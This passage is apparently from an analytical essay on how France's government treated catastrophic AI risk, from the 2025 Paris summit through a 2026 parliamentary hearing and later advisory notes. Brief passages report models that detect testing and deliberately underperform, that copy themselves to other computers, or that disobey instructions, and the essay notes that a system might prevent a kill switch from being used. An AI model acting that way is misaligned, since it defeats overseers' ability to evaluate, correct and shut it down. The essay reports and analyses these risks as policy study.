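Bouverot had hinted at the summit's commercial side in July 2024. She described Choose France, Macron's yearly meeting for foreign investors at Versailles, and said that officials from other countries were asking whether she would organise something similar for them. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a campaign group concerned with existential risk, had predicted that Paris would look like "a French industry fair". That description overlooks the months of work people put into public data and jobs, but the summit did include a full day of industry events at Station F.

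### Reactions

Safety researchers were disappointed with the summit, several of them before it began. Stuart Russell said beforehand that people who cared about safety thought the French had downgraded it. Afterwards, Bengio said the leaders had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. RUSI considered it a setback for managing AI risks worldwide.

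Critics more concerned with present-day problems had reason to complain too. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that the summit was meant to tackle dangers such as job losses and climate damage, but largely celebrated AI's benefits. Sundar Pichai of Google said the biggest risk could be missing out, and Arthur Mensch also argued for moving faster. This criticism is more awkward for the organisers than Russell's because they had defended the broader agenda as a way to make room for risks that affect people now, yet on the main stage those risks had to compete with sales pitches.

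Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think-tank, told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, they often end up with platitudes. She thought "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing unless the signatories agreed on a definition. The same is true of "safe", which the declaration also leaves undefined.

Five days before the summit, Bouverot told deputies that its purpose was to create momentum in each field, through concrete actions or a wider consensus, and to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. By that standard, she could claim a good result. The summit produced a funded foundation and a declaration that China and India both signed, and it drew far more investment than the committee had requested. She had also told reporters that she didn't want to talk "only about the risks", and the summit covered much more than those.

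The government seems to have been satisfied, since Bouverot and Poupard later became co-chairs of its new advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Patrick Chaize, one of the senators who had criticised French AI policy on behalf of OPECST, became a member.

### How much did Trump change?

The summit's name and five themes date from the summer of 2024, when Bouverot was saying openly that she didn't know who would win the American election. Trump took office three weeks before the summit, and some people saw his influence throughout it. At the hearing on 5 February, the deputy Michel Guiniot said that a panel on "efficient" AI governance sounded rather like Elon Musk's new department of government efficiency. Bouverot replied that her team had chosen the panel titles well over two weeks earlier, and the timing of the name and themes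 supports her.

The declaration does not read like a concession to Washington either. Its title includes the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which a host who wanted Vance's signature would have deleted first.

Trump limited what any host could have achieved. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Park declaration, but Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office, so the United States would never have supported a text with firm duties for AI developers. Stargate and DeepSeek had also made governments eager to compete. Even the British government, which had started the summits because of catastrophic risk, published a plan in January 2025 to speed up the use of AI and boost growth. If the British had drafted the Paris agenda, they would probably have kept a longer session on security and still failed to get an American signature.

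But without asking Washington, the organisers could have put loss of control on the programme, compared the companies' safety frameworks in public, and asked Chinese developers to join the Seoul commitments while a Chinese delegation was in Paris. They could also have added a sentence to the declaration welcoming Bengio's report. Most of the governments that had backed the report also signed the declaration, so they would have had little reason to object.

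## How seriously did France take catastrophic risk, and has that changed?

We can judge how seriously France took catastrophic risk by the statements it signed, the money it spent, the staff it assigned, the binding rules it accepted and the agendas it controlled. Statements alone are weak evidence, because governments often sign warnings and then do nothing about them. A sentence welcoming Bengio's report would have proved very little, because the organisers of the Paris summit could have written it with almost no effort.

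Money and staff are better evidence of how seriously a government takes a risk than signatures are, because the government has to take them away from something else. Binding rules are most informative when they burden a company that ministers like. Setting an agenda requires little sacrifice, but a host can choose it fairly freely, so it shows what the host cares about.

| Measure | Strong sign of concern | France by February 2025 |
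|---|---|---|
| Statements | Naming mass harm or loss of control, with steps to follow | Signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul, then hosted a declaration that named neither danger |
| Money | A budget for testing dangerous capabilities | No figure in INESIA's launch announcement |
| Staff | A team that does little else | Specialists from four existing bodies, brought together ten days before the summit |
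| Binding rules | Support for duties on the most capable models, including French ones | Tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct, then voted for the AI Act |
| Agendas | Sessions on weapons and on loss of control | Malicious use under "trusted AI", nothing on loss of control |

France's record is poor compared with Britain's but fairly ordinary compared with most other countries'. Germany, for instance, was slower to set up an institute. French agencies may also have studied AI-assisted weapons in secret. But France had asked to host the summit that followed Bletchley Park and Seoul, so it is fair to expect more of it than of a country that only attended.

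### What France signed

France's first statement on catastrophic risk was also its strongest. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), France and the other signatories worried about deliberate misuse of models and about "unintended issues of control", when a system doesn't do what humans want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said these risks are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. Four months later, the committee played down most of these concerns.

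France could sign without promising much. The signatories agreed that countries' approaches might differ with "national circumstances", and that rules should be proportionate and favour innovation. Their most concrete aim was to develop tools for safety testing and the public-sector expertise to use them. France created an institute for that fifteen months later, which was slow but better than many signatories managed. Macron didn't attend the summit and was in effect represented by his economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, though most other heads of government stayed away too.

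In May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI. In the Chinese version, China and France's *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024), the two governments recognise "potential and actually existing" risks. The English report by the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), refers to "potential and actual risks". Neuillé writes that the declaration addressed "existential risks", but Neuillé or a translator may have confused "existing" with "existential".

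Macron and Xi promised "effective measures" against these risks, but the phrase could cover anything from fraud to an engineered pandemic. They were more specific about wanting governance flexible enough for a fast-moving technology, protection for personal data and for people whose works AI systems use, and help for developing countries against cyber threats. They also wanted to build on work at the United Nations, as the French organisers later did in Paris. The two presidents cited the declaration again when Macron visited China in December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

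Two weeks after Xi's visit, France joined more than twenty other countries in a much more explicit ministerial statement in Seoul. The ministers mentioned models that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. In a September 2024 declaration, Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called their approach "risk-aware, human-centred and innovation-friendly" (Government of Canada, 2024).

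France signed strong language when Britain or South Korea hosted, and milder language when France hosted or when Macron was one of two leaders issuing the text. This pattern suggests that French negotiators were willing to accept warnings about catastrophe but rarely asked for them, although it rests on only four or five texts, and other governments had their own preferences.

### What Macron said

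Macron has talked about AI risk since he launched the national AI strategy. In an interview with Wired in March 2018, he worried that companies could use health data to select their customers, and that this could damage national cohesion. He also said he was "dead against" letting machines decide to kill without human intervention. This second concern is about control over a choice armies make when they deploy a weapon. It differs from the fear of losing control of AI, which is about systems that act against their operators' choices.

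By December 2023, in Toulouse, Macron's main worry was that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented. At the Paris summit he promised a "Notre-Dame" approach to AI, referring to the cathedral France had rebuilt in five years by simplifying procedures, and said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. The next day, just after J.D. Vance attacked European regulation, Macron defended it, saying "we need these rules for AI to move forward".

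In Paris, Macron therefore defended rules with the committee's argument for evaluation, that people won't use technology they don't trust. This argument can justify quite strict rules for a medical device, because patients notice when devices fail. It is a weaker reason to prepare for a disaster that has never happened, because people may trust a model completely until someone uses it to make a weapon.

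### Five explanations

In *Introduction to French AI Policy*, Lucie Philippon argues that sceptics alone can't explain why France paid less attention to catastrophic risk than Britain did, because other countries had influential sceptics too. She thinks the difference was that France lacked prominent people raising the alarm. Britain certainly had more of them, and it had research centres on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge. She warned, though, that she was less sure of her interpretations than of her facts. French officials had at least encountered the case for taking catastrophic risk seriously, because they signed the Bletchley Park declaration and the committee opened its discussion of danger with a warning about extinction.

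A second possibility is that the state was protecting Mistral. This would explain the fight over the AI Act, but not why France had promoted open AI for years before Mistral existed.

Pouget suggests that officials saw safety rules as barriers that would help large American companies stay ahead. His best evidence is the committee's reaction to an American executive order that required cloud providers to tell the US government when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. The committee described this requirement as a way to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance. Pouget notes that the order also imposed reporting duties on American developers, but the committee seems to have given this little weight. French officials could have held this view even if France had no AI company of its own to protect.

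It is also possible that ministers chose sceptics as advisers. Philippon observed that none of the summit's organisers seemed to expect a catastrophe from AI in the next few years, and that some had spoken against such concerns. Ministers may have chosen them because they wanted to hear that the danger was exaggerated, or because they wanted advice on growth and picked well-known people who happened to be sceptical.

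Finally, the scientists disagreed. At a hearing in April 2026, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled what two of them had told OPECST for its 2024 report. Yann LeCun compared progress in AI to digging, and expected researchers to hit a layer of granite. Yoshua Bengio thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive very soon. The two men had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so politicians could hardly choose between them on credentials. British ministers faced the same disagreement but took more precautions.

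Several of these explanations can be true together, but they lead us to expect different things after the summit.

| Explanation | What we should see in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few people made the case | Policy changes once safety groups get a hearing, even if the same officials stay |
| The state protected Mistral | France accepts tests and promises that cost Mistral little, and resists duties that would delay its models |
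| Officials saw safety rules as American barriers | France supports testing that it or Europe controls, and distrusts American companies' warnings |
| Ministers chose sceptical advisers | The advice changes when the advisers do |
| Scientists disagreed | Concern grows as results come in, soonest where the results are clearest |

Internal documents would be a better test, especially the advice Macron received before Bletchley Park and the drafts of the November 2023 paper on foundation models. A list of everyone the committee heard, with what they said about risk, would also help test Philippon's explanation. France's public register of lobbyists is less useful because companies declare the subjects they lobbied on and the kinds of officials they approached, but not individual meetings.

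### The summit in India

At the next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Macron spoke about protecting children online and about Europe as a place that was safe but also open to innovation. Child protection deserved his time because AI was already harming children, for instance when people used it to make sexual images of them. But his speech was close to what he had said in Paris and gave little sign that he had become more worried about catastrophic risk.

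### Parliament hears the case for concern

Six weeks later, OPECST held the hearing at which Sabatou recalled the two scientists. The office's president, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, opened by saying that some developments were arriving faster than its members had imagined, according to the minutes (OPECST, *Où va l’IA*, 2026).

Several researchers confirmed this. Patrick Pérez, who runs Kyutai, said that language models had gone from primary school to university level in some fields within a year, and that coding agents had transformed software development. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy head for science, said that models had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. He also listed loss of control among the problems with AI agents. Inria is a member of INESIA, so this concern existed within the institute that is supposed to study it.

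Others were more sceptical. Laurent Simon, a professor in Bordeaux who works on trustworthy AI, denied that "reasoning" models really reason. He compared them to a novel in which a character talks through his thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Andler pointed out that researchers never overcome some obstacles. But a model can be dangerous without reasoning as a mathematician does, if its answers are good enough.

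Arthur Grimonpont, head of advocacy at CeSIA, then gave the members the kind of warning that had been missing from the 2024 hearing. He described four risks that are systemic in the AI Act's sense:

- Fake content and fake accounts could make it harder for people to know what to believe.
- Models with expert knowledge of virology could help people with modest means to develop a pathogen.
- Attackers could gain an advantage over defenders and disable hospitals, transport or power grids.
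- Some models can tell when someone is testing them and deliberately do badly, or copy themselves to other computers, at least in experiments.

Grimonpont said that biosecurity experts thought AI had already made an artificial pandemic five times as likely. He probably meant a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Both figures are experts' guesses, so the fivefold increase is less solid than Grimonpont made it sound.

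He recommended that France defend and apply existing European laws, put safety conditions on large public investments in AI, and encourage a binding treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new treaty would ban uses and capabilities of AI that create unacceptable risks across borders.

Senator Corinne Narassiguin had called superhuman AI "uncertain and distant" in 2024. Her tone had clearly changed when she answered that existential risks "remain very present" and that people had somewhat set them aside to concentrate on nearer ones. But her next question was about technological sovereignty, and no member asked Grimonpont how a treaty would work or what France should do about biological weapons.

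Piednoir ended the discussion by saying that nobody could stop AI. He wanted safeguards where possible, especially against the looting of personal data and breaches of copyright, but thought it "illusory" to go further. He then recalled a French video about a paperclip factory, which someone had mentioned when OPECST presented its 2024 report. The video is based on a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more. Piednoir said it had made a strong impression on the members, and Grimonpont told him that CeSIA had co-produced it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on OPECST's scientific council, remarked that it showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature.

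This exchange is evidence both for and against Philippon's explanation. A small group had reached the members with its argument, and they still remembered it more than a year later. But hearing the argument had not persuaded Piednoir to act on it. He was also answering a stronger claim than Grimonpont had made, since a treaty against particular capabilities wouldn't stop AI altogether.

The DGE's representative, Alexis Bacot, focused on how companies could use AI more. He presented the AI Act as a framework of trust that would encourage them to adopt AI. The session was about adoption, so his focus is unsurprising, but the committee and Macron had given the same reason for regulation.

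### The Mythos note

Later that month, the government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, responded to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) asked readers neither to panic nor to deny the problem. Bouverot and Poupard co-chaired the council, so the note is good evidence of whether the government's advisers had changed their minds.

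They were no more trusting of AI companies than before. The council wrote that boasting about a model's "dangerousness" is a clever way to advertise it and attract investors. It recalled that in February 2019 OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it six months later. (OpenAI released the full version after nine months.) Companies do have this incentive, but outsiders could check the claim about Mythos better than the one about GPT-2, because the British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos. The council quoted the institute's reassuring finding, that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security, which shows the importance of basic precautions, but left out the more worrying finding, that the model had succeeded against a simulated company network.

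The council's practical advice was more cautious than its remarks about marketing. It explained that AI would help people find and repair flaws faster, which should make software safer. But each repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use AI to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Many organisations were already too overloaded to keep up, and some industrial systems had no regular updates. In 2024 the committee had treated access to AI as the main condition for defenders to keep the balance with attackers, but the council saw that defenders would also need time and staff.

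The council also admitted that France knew much less about the most capable models than Britain, the United States and China did. It called for Europe to move faster in building its capacity to evaluate models, with INESIA and leading AI laboratories at the centre of the effort. The committee had already wanted France to be able to evaluate advanced systems, but the council treated this as far more urgent.

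The council worried that France could lose expertise as well as be attacked. It noted that Anthropic had shared Mythos with about forty organisations, almost all of them American, and predicted that talented people would gather around the companies and laboratories working on the best models.

### The Delors Institute and human control

The Jacques Delors Institute, a mainstream pro-European think-tank, also published concerns about controlling AI. They appeared in Barichella's *Révolution des technologies de l’intelligence artificielle à l’horizon 2035* (June 2026), a study of AI up to 2035 commissioned by CRiP, a French club of IT managers. Drawing on 460 survey responses and about a dozen interviews, Barichella reported that engineers working on the next generation of AI had seen systems disobey instructions. He wanted "kill switches" that can turn a system off immediately, quick ways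 to alert developers, and effective human supervision throughout a model's life.

A kill switch works only if operators notice the problem in time and the system can't prevent them from using it. It also can't shut down an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the proposal shows that people outside the small AI safety groups had begun to treat disobedient systems as a practical problem.

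Barichella's spending plans are closer to France's traditional priorities. He proposed that the European Union and its members spend at least €100 billion by 2030 to protect the parts of the economy that AI disrupts, and at least €300 billion by 2035 to reduce dependence on foreign technology. He also wanted to ban more kinds of AI, but his main examples were facial recognition and other biometric systems. He complained that officials were too slow to revise the AI Act and that companies assessed themselves too often. He proposed annual updates to the risk categories and more outside checks, which would also help with dangerous models.

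### The government's response in autumn 2026

The government itself acted later in the year, through the German partnership on evaluation, Macron's defence council on AI and, in November, the Paris call for AI security. The call went further than the summit's declaration by naming loss of control.

The call was France's clearest response to demands that companies slow down the development of the most powerful models, but it asked for much less. Both Grimonpont's treaty and the halt that Pause IA wants would need better evaluation. But evaluation delays a dangerous model only if someone has decided beforehand which results should stop its release, and the presidency announced no such rule.

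### Which explanation fits best?

The order in which French institutions changed fits the scientific explanation fairly well. They first became more urgent about cyberattacks, where the British institute had published clear results, and later, more vaguely, about loss of control, where most of the evidence comes from artificial experiments. But the cyber results had been worrying since at least December 2025, and Macron's speech in New Delhi two months later showed little sign of their influence.

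Mythos also raised the issue of dependence on American companies, which French officials had cared about for much longer than catastrophic risk. An American company decided who could use a powerful tool, and it chose almost no Europeans. Pouget's explanation accounts for the French reaction better than the others do. The council distrusted Anthropic's warning but also wanted Europe to be able to test such models itself, as we would expect from people who suspect that safety is partly a cover for American dominance. The evidence probably persuaded French officials that advanced models mattered for security, and the fear of dependence made them act.

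The choice of sceptical advisers explains less, because France got more cautious advice without replacing them. Bouverot and Poupard were still advising the government when the council asked for faster work on evaluation. Philippon was right that French politicians would listen to safety groups, as Narassiguin's answer shows, but no public evidence connects those groups to the decisions of autumn 2026.

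Mistral gave up little by supporting the Paris call. We would expect this if the state were still protecting the company, but a government that had completely changed its mind might also have started with a voluntary call. We will be able to tell which explanation is right when French ministers have to vote on a rule that could delay one of Mistral's models.
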